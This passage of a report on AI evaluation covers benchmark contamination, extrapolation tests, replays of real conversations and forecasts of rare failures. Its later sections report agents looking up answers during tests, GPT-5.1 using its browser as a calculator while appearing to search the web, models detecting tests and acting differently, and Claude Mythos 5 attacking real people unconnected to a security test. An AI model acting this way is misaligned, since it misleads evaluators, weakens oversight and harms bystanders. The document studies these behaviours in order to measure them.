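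ERNIE drops from first place to last on the adjusted average. But this average understates what a model can do, because it counts every leaked question as wrong, even those the model could have answered anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. It had recited 80.1% of the problems, so the 17.2% comes from the remaining 19.9%. Its accuracy on those was about 86%, slightly below its accuracy of about 92% on the recited ones. The test can't show whether ERNIE is good at arithmetic or had also trained on problems that it didn't recite.

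Contamination also affects the later stages of training, when developers turn base models into assistants and agents. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, is to harmonize a melody, and its hidden tests check the range of each of the four voices. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was prompted to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges, although none was in the task. During normal work, its output included such hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, and a model could infer some requirements from convention.

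### Equivalents that filters miss

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, usually by searching for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for equivalents, which are training examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They could do this for the model Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the data from the first stage.

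Equivalents were found for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of contest problems from the website CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

The researchers then tested whether training on equivalents of some questions improves accuracy on others. They wrote equivalents of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, and trained Olmo 3 further on them. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by about as much on the other half. Training on passages that were merely similar to the questions made little difference. In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed in four equivalents of each question per 10,000 training examples. In three models, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because accuracy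 fell during training on clean data.

A question that no model has seen may therefore still be of a familiar kind. It is less clear whether the gain reflects a real skill. Olmo's accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, but that is close to guessing, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show improvement. Training on equivalents of the Python exercises also raised Olmo's HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, which suggests that it had learned something useful beyond one benchmark.

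### Questions newer than the model

A date-based test uses only questions published after the model's training cutoff. The best-known example is LiveCodeBench. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the benchmark's maintainers keep collecting new problems from three programming sites and use the release dates to choose which ones to test a model on.

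If the developer's stated cut-off is correct, the model can't have trained on the published text of a question released after that date. But the question may still call for an algorithm that hundreds of older problems use. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out that nobody can measure how far a new problem lies from training data they can't see. Other things, including difficulty, may also change with the date, as with time splits in drug data.

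Comparing two models with different training cut-offs can help separate the effect of having seen the test problems in training from the effect of their difficulty. Suppose model A's training data end in December and model B's end the following June, and an evaluator tests both on 200 problems from each half of the new year.

| Model | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| A, trained on data up to December | 50% | 46% |
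| B, trained on data up to June | 68% | 54% |

Both sets are new to A, so its drop of 4 points suggests that the later problems are slightly harder. B drops by 14 points, and the additional 10 points may be because it had seen the earlier problems. This estimate assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally. The evidence is also weak, because the standard error of the 10-point difference is about 7 points if the models' errors are independent.

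A newly released benchmark offers similar protection, but not for long. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy new benchmarks to code repositories, forums and other datasets. In May 2026 VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 led the coding benchmark DeepSWE with 70%, while Kimi K2.6 solved 24% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none, although it had scored 39% on the older SWE-Bench Pro. Harder tasks may explain part of that drop.

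*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was solving 83.8% of 89 DeepSWE tasks by November. It also reports scores on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of those tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell to 68.0% on MaxxBench, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

A model that repeats a remembered solution will fail a modified task, just as copying a near-match's label failed in the blood-brain barrier study when the correct label was the opposite. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, so recall may not explain the whole drop. K3.1 Pro solved far more of the modified tasks than K2.6 had solved of the originals. Although the test conditions differed, recall of specific solutions is unlikely to explain most of that progress.

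Agents can also find answers during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which come from bugs that programmers had already fixed. In 63% of its successes, the model had looked up the fix instead of working it out. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers sealed the project's history and restricted internet access. Using questions published after the training cut-off doesn't prevent this if the agent can search the web for the solutions.

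### Secret questions

Keeping the questions private can protect them for longer. *M-GATE* (2026) describes a grammar and translation benchmark with a public leaderboard, some public sample questions and a private test set. It notes that contamination can't be undone. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for errors or repeat the test. Testing a closed model also usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

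Some of the most prominent private tests come from the ARC Prize Foundation. Its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark is a set of visual puzzles that people can solve without special training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in 2025. A year later, the winning score was 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The winning systems can run offline, so the organizers don't have to send the puzzles to an outside company.

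ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small video games with no instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on unpublished games. By November, ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and GPT-6.2 at 100%.

The test conditions account for part of this rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for one model on the same unpublished games. The model's best score was 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. So a low score on an unfamiliar task may reflect a lack of memory instead of an inability to generalize.

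Current models can evidently learn the rules of games they have not played before. With the second kind of software, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system whose agents learn the rules by trying short sequences of actions, then saving confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files. The system scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without any training on the test games.

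A private test can't establish how different its games are from the ones a model has trained on. Developers can build any number of similar games for training, and the MuSR experiment shows how much practice on one part of a benchmark can help with another. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, which many real tasks lack. Even a score of 100% doesn't show how much stranger a game would have to be before the model failed.

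### From easy questions to hard ones

An evaluator can fine-tune an open model on chosen examples, which makes it possible to train on easy questions and test on hard ones. Such a split by difficulty is the closest equivalent of a target-tail split for tasks without a numerical target.

Early results were mixed. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models tuned on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models tuned on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that tuning on easy problems did not necessarily help a model solve harder ones, but that models trained to judge answers to easy problems could also judge answers to harder ones. Ding and colleagues found that the benefit of tuning on easier problems shrank as the difficulty gap between the tuning and test problems grew. All three studies relied at least partly on human ratings of difficulty, such as school grade.

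Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from models' answers instead. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. If θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain a table of right and wrong answers. Kordi and colleagues took the answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets from a public leaderboard, then divided each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty.

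Seven models were tuned on questions from one difficulty group at a time and tested on the other groups. The gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes the tuned model did worse than before tuning. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on the easier ones. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalized moderately well across difficulty levels, but the Llama models did not.

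The results also cast doubt on human ratings. The number of reasoning steps in a solution had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems.

Some of the weak generalization may come from a lack of training data, since the smallest dataset has 756 questions, or only about 76 in each group. The seven models are all from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how well current models would generalize. It also didn't withhold the hard questions the way a tail split does, because the models may have seen them before tuning.

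A question can be hard even if it resembles the training data. It may depend on an obscure fact, or its answer key may be wrong, which makes even the best models appear to fail. Choosing the hardest questions selects for wrong answer keys, much as choosing extreme measured values selects for noise. Measuring difficulty with thousands of models averages out their lucky guesses but does not correct the key.

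Another problem is that no models have answered newly written questions yet, so the difficulty of these questions can't be estimated from past answers. Language models' own difficulty ratings are a poor substitute. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), all the language models tested had trouble identifying hard items from a large reading and writing exam, and GPT 5.4 tended to rate items as too easy.

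### Longer inputs and new combinations

Before large language models, researchers tested extrapolation in language by withholding long sentences or new combinations of familiar words. Lake and Baroni introduced the best-known of these tests, SCAN, in 2018. It requires a network to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Networks made almost no errors on a random split, but when the training sequences had at most 22 actions and the test sequences had 24 to 48, the best network got about 21% of the test commands right.

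In 2020, Keysers and colleagues published CFQ, a set of questions that a model has to turn into database queries. They split it so that the basic elements, such as individual words and relations, are about equally common in training and testing, but the combinations differ as much as possible. Let pₖ be the share of combination k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. Their measure of the difference is

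D = 1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 qₖ^0.9.

D is 0 if the two sets contain the same combinations in the same proportions, and 1 if they have none in common. Networks that got more than 95% right on a random split averaged less than 20% on the most divergent splits. Splitting the data by divergence was an early form of controlled distance, and it worked because the researchers trained the networks from scratch.

Large pretrained models mostly solved SCAN and CFQ in 2022. Zhou and colleagues showed a model 14 worked examples of how to break SCAN commands into smaller parts, and it got at least 99% right on every split, including the length split. Drozdov and colleagues used a similar method to reach 95% on CFQ with about 1% of the usual training data.

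These scores no longer show that a model can handle lengths or combinations absent from its training, because only the examples in the prompt were limited in length and SCAN had been public for four years. But memorized answers do not explain the result on SCAN, since the same model got only 16% right on the length split when the prompt asked it to reason step by step without first breaking up the command.

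### Puzzles with controlled coverage

Evaluators can also generate new problems and set how much help each one gives the solver. *CELLARC* (Lžičař, 2025) does this with cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change in steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its neighbours. A puzzle shows five rows before and after the change, and the solver has to predict the outcome for a sixth.

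The main measure of distance is coverage, the fraction of windows in the sixth row that also appear in the examples. A window is a cell together with the neighbours that can affect it. If the row has ten windows and six appear in the examples, coverage is 0.6. The solver can look up those six but has to infer the other four from the pattern of the rule.

Lžičař generated about 95,000 training puzzles and two test sets of 1,000 puzzles each. The interpolation set resembles the training puzzles, while the extrapolation set has the lowest coverage and the most active and disordered rules. The table gives the percentage of cells each solver predicted correctly. To save money, Lžičař tested GPT-5 on only 100 puzzles from each set.

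| Solver | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.3 | 48.1 |
| Small neural network trained on the puzzles | 58.0 | 32.4 |
| Look-up table built from the five examples | 52.5 | 29.8 |
| The most common colour in the examples, for every cell | 50.4 | 28.2 |

The network's accuracy was 26 points lower on the extrapolation set than on the interpolation set. The last solver, which never trains on the puzzles, fell by 22 points, so most of the network's drop comes from puzzles that are harder to guess. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between that solver's score and a perfect score that each system closed. The network closed about 15% of the gap on the interpolation set and 6% on the extrapolation set, so its performance did fall by this measure too. GPT-5 closed about 24% and 28%, though those figures are rough because its samples were smaller.

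By this measure, GPT-5 did no worse on the extrapolation set. The two sets are named for their relation to the 95,000 training puzzles, which GPT-5 did not use. For GPT-5 they are just an easier set and a harder set, and it is unknown how close either is to its own training data. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its scores do not indicate what current models can do.

Anyone can produce more puzzles with the public generator, so an evaluator can always test on new ones, but a developer can also use it to train a model on millions of puzzles.

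### Sparse coverage and no coverage

Researchers have to build both the training data and the test problems to know the true distance between them. Voigt and colleagues did so with about 7 million arithmetic programs, each with at most six operations. A model receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a program that reproduces them. The researchers measured the distance between programs both by their structure and by the shape of the curve they produce.

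They first tested sparse coverage, where every kind of program can appear in training but some are rare. They drew three training sets of a million programs each, favouring variety in structure in one, variety in behaviour in another, and both in the third. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved on its first attempt.

| Training programs | Test: varied in both | Test: varied behaviour | Test: varied structure |
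|---|---|---|---|
| Varied structure | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Varied behaviour | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Varied in both | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

The model trained on varied behaviour had the best single score but did badly on the other two tests. On the test that varied in both respects, it solved about half as many problems as the model trained on similar data.

In the second experiment, the training data did not cover the test region. The researchers trained models only on the 80% of programs closest to the centre of the collection and tested them on the outer 20%. When they measured distance by behaviour, the models solved 13.1% of problems both inside and outside the training region. When they measured it by structure, the success rate fell from 18.8% inside the region to 13.0% outside, a relative drop of about 30%. The models could produce unfamiliar curves from familiar pieces of code,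 but they had more trouble writing unfamiliar code.

Some of that drop may occur because programs with unusual structures are harder for any model to write. A comparison model trained partly on the outer programs, like the one Bradshaw and colleagues used for chemical reactions, would show how much of the drop is due to this difficulty. Comparing models within a column of the table of sparse coverage avoids the problem, since all of them are given the same test.

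Under sparse coverage, the unfamiliar problems that models solved were also closer to the training data, on average, than the ones they failed. Larger models did better, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power. Voigt and colleagues suggest that commercial models score highly on coding benchmarks because their training data lie close to almost any benchmark problem. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it used small networks that wrote each program directly, without the intermediate steps that current models work through.

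### A curve without a withheld case

An outside evaluator can still control distance and plot performance against it, as in a tail split. One way is to write a private puzzle generator with a setting for distance, such as the share of a puzzle's rule that the examples reveal. The evaluator fixes the settings before testing, generates a few hundred puzzles at each one and reports accuracy at every setting. Giving all the models the same software and memory prevents differences in test conditions from being mistaken for differences in ability.

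Each point on the curve also needs a baseline, because distant puzzles are often harder to guess. CellARC used the most-common-colour solver as a baseline. A small network trained from scratch on known data is also useful, because the evaluator can retrain it with examples from the far end and see how much they help.

The shape of the curve can suggest why a model fails. If accuracy drops sharply after a trivial change to a published task and then levels off, the model may have memorized the original. A steady decline as the examples reveal less of the rule suggests that the model has trouble inferring it.

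The evaluator can no longer guarantee that the model has never trained on such cases. The curve measures distance from the examples in the prompt or from a published reference set, and the model may have trained on similar puzzles from another source. With an open-data model such as Olmo 3, the evaluator can at least search the training data for such puzzles. For other models, a high score at the far end shows that the model can solve those puzzles, but not that it learned to do so from simpler ones. To estimate how well the model will handle people's actual requests, the evaluator needs a sample of real use.

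## Judging AI assistants and agents in use

Someone responsible for an AI assistant usually needs to know how good its answers are on average in real use, and how often it does something seriously harmful. A sample of a thousand conversations is enough to estimate average quality well, but serious harm may occur in only one conversation in a million, which a sample that size is unlikely to include.

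### Sampling real conversations

If the system is already in use, the evaluator can draw conversations at random and have people or a grading model judge them. If reviewers find 820 of 1,000 conversations satisfactory, the satisfactory share of all conversations is about 82%, give or take 2.4 percentage points. As with the pollution map, the evaluator has to choose which unit to sample, since a random sample of conversations gives more weight to heavy users than a random sample of people does.

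A model that nobody has used yet has no conversations to sample, so OpenAI replays an older model's conversations using the new one. It published a first version of this method, called production evaluations, in December 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, models recognised these as tests far less often than they did standard pre-release tests.

The replays also exposed a new fault in GPT-5.1, which used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This "calculator hacking" made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. In a passage that the forum user Jayjader reposted, OpenAI explained that a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools. All the replayed conversations came from the earlier GPT-5, so replaying old traffic can reveal behaviour that only the new model has.

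The 2026 successor to this work, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, turns the replays into forecasts:

1. Pick random messages that users sent to the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a grading model count the known kinds.
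4. Use the share of bad replies as a forecast, and compare it with the share after release.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but used a method they had improved after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

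### How good the forecasts were

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts did so in 7 of the 13. Those prompts also come from real conversations, but OpenAI selected them because existing models handled them badly, and it warns that error rates on them "are not representative of average production traffic".

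Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so assuming that nothing would change could also give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the replays beat that assumption on only 11 of the 20 kinds, and they were no better on average. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replays did better on 8. Developers most need forecasts for these larger changes, though nobody knows beforehand which kinds will change that much.

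Williams and colleagues made their largest forecasting error on calculator hacking, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 when the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any remaining gap had to come from differences between the replay software and the live product, and these accounted for most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, at least over these few months.

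Misbehaviour rates also varied while a single model was in service, often by more than they differed from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Evaluators should keep sampling after release, because one week's sample may not describe the following month.

### Whose conversations the sample leaves out

Privacy rules limit what the forecasts cover. The researchers used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and they removed identifying details automatically. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees' chats and requests that other companies' software sends to the model. They also dropped conversations with attached files because of technical limits. The forecasts describe only the remaining consumer chats, so a company that uses the same model to process contracts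 can't assume its own rates will be similar.

Outsiders have no access to these conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data, and were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. OpenAI notes that people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and that people's use of AI has changed since 2023.

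Agents pose another problem because they act on files, websites and other systems outside the conversation. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the response to each of the agent's actions. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a store of past responses and read-only versions of network services.

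They then showed a third model, the judge, pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell the sessions apart would pick the simulation 50% of the time. But the simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have overlooked the same flaws.

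### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 random conversations and finds no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below that. At a rate of 0.3%, ten million conversations would contain about 30,000 failures. For a sample of n conversations with no failures, the limit is about 3/n.

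| Random conversations with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

These limits assume that the reviewer never misses a failure. If a grading model misses half the failures, every figure in the last two columns doubles. False alarms also matter when failures are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure and the grading model wrongly flags one in 1,000. A million conversations will then produce about 100 failures and 1,000 false alarms, so a person has to check the flagged cases before anyone can report a failure rate.

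Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replays can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in every ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. For rare but severe risks, OpenAI itself considers traditional tests better than replays.

One remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and apply the correction described earlier for unequal sampling. Suppose 1% of conversations involve dangerous chemicals, and an evaluator draws 1,000 from that group and finds no failures. The failure rate within the group is then below 0.3%, which limits the group's failures to 0.003% of all conversations, or 300 in ten million instead of 30,000. The other 99% still need their own sample. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future work, but warn that old conversations may not trigger dangers from a model's new abilities.

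When investigators know what a failure looks like, they can search for it instead of relying on a random sample. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one such search in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for cases where Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents already known and no others as serious. If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. But a targeted search can miss failures that don't leave the expected signs.

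### Projecting from the riskiest queries

A sample with no failures still contains information about how close the model came to failing. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe reply once might produce a harmful reply once in every 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for each query in a small sample, then use the highest estimates to forecast the model's behavior on many more queries.

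Let p be the chance that a query produces the bad output. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries whose score is above ψ. Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use for record floods, suggests that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

will often hold approximately, with a negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. The riskiest query in n has a share of about 1/n above it, so its forecast score is

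Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and its forecast chance of a bad output is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). In other words, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a chance p of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 0.1%. With natural logarithms, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in queries gives the forecasts.

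| Number of queries | −log p for the riskiest | Chance that it produces a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.19 | 11% |

Small chances also add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance. This rose to 86% when they projected from 900 queries to 90,000.

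Some of the other forecasts were far off. Errors in the main tests averaged a factor of about 50 on a logarithmic scale. If this average covers the same forecasts as the earlier 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was still below 0.02. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

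Such small chances are hard to estimate. In most tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's internal word probabilities, to avoid generating thousands of replies. Outside evaluators often can't see those probabilities, and a harmful reply can take many other forms. In a smaller test that generated 100 or 500 replies per query, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

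The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. This was true by design in the experiments, because the same model wrote both sets of queries. Attackers, however, change their requests when they learn what works, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. The researchers also tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the sample size, and the last row of the table goes well beyond that.

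With this method, the evaluator extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small sample to the riskiest in a large one. A tail split instead changes the model's training data to test whether the model can extrapolate. The evaluator's extrapolation can succeed even for a model that generalizes badly, as long as the model's failures become more common in a regular way, but it gives no information about how the model would behave on kinds of queries missing from the sample.

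### Predicting accuracy without answers

Evaluators usually have far more conversations than they can grade. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on new inputs without using the right answers. One uses the model's confidence. Suppose that, on familiar cases, a model is right 90% of the time and its confidence is above 0.6 equally often. If its confidence is above 0.6 on only 70% of the new inputs, the method predicts an accuracy of 70%. Another method uses how often different models give the same answer.

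Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 data sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each data set, they ranked the models by predicted accuracy and by actual accuracy, and counted a method as effective if the two rankings had a correlation above 0.7. The table gives results for seven of the data sets.

| New inputs | Confidence method | Agreement method | Effective methods out of ten |
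|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos with added noise or blur (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects against unfamiliar backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Product reviews by other customers (Amazon) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 3 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue images from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Faces of blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
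| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods worked on artificially damaged images, which earlier studies had relied on heavily, but failed on many natural changes. For example, the models classified blond men as not blond because most blond people in the training photos were women, and the models had learned to associate blond hair with women. As with the clouded satellite pictures, the models were confident when they made these errors, so their confidence couldn't be used to detect them.

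A method can count as effective in this benchmark if it ranks models correctly, even if it gets their accuracy wrong. All the tasks are classification, and only two of the data sets contain text, so the results provide little direct evidence about assistants that write long answers or agents that take actions. An evaluator could use these methods to choose which conversations to review first. To estimate accuracy, the evaluator could grade a random sample of conversations, which requires no assumption about confidence. With 400 conversations and accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points.

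### When a model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently if it works out that it is being tested, so its score can be wrong even when the inputs are perfectly representative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

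A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked such awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

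If a model can detect tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour could be far below the real one. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of cases in real use and in tests it doesn't detect, but never in tests it does detect. If it detects 90% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate.

Re-splitting the data can't remove the shift from testing to real use. An evaluator can hold out a random tenth of a test collection, a whole cluster or the hardest cases, but every held-out case still reaches the model as part of a test. Any cues the model picks up on, such as an exam-like format or an artificial scenario, are present on both sides of the split. Reweighting also fails, as it did for the mountains without pollution sensors, because the collection contains no cases from real use.

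Replaying real conversations removes many of the cues that a model is being tested. To measure this with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for reasoning about how it was being overseen or graded.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
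|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The replays were almost as hard to recognise as real use, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model would be continuing conversations that contain another model's replies, which might reveal the test. The SWE-Bench row also shows that a model can have every means of recognising a test without mentioning an alignment test in its reasoning, so a fall in stated suspicion is weak reassurance. Forkast reports such a fall, from 43% of samples for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

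Models also make the opposite mistake, treating real targets as simulated. In July 2026, during a security test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

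Another approach changes the model instead of the test data. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to write code in one style during tests and another in use. They then added a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity, which suppressed its recognition of the test and made it behave as it would in use. They could check this because they had trained in that behaviour themselves. Nobody knows in advance how a commercial model will behave in use, so developers also need to grade a random sample of real conversations in the same way after release and compare the failure rates with those from the test. A difference may come from test recognition or from faults in the simulation, and developers find it only after the failures have reached users.
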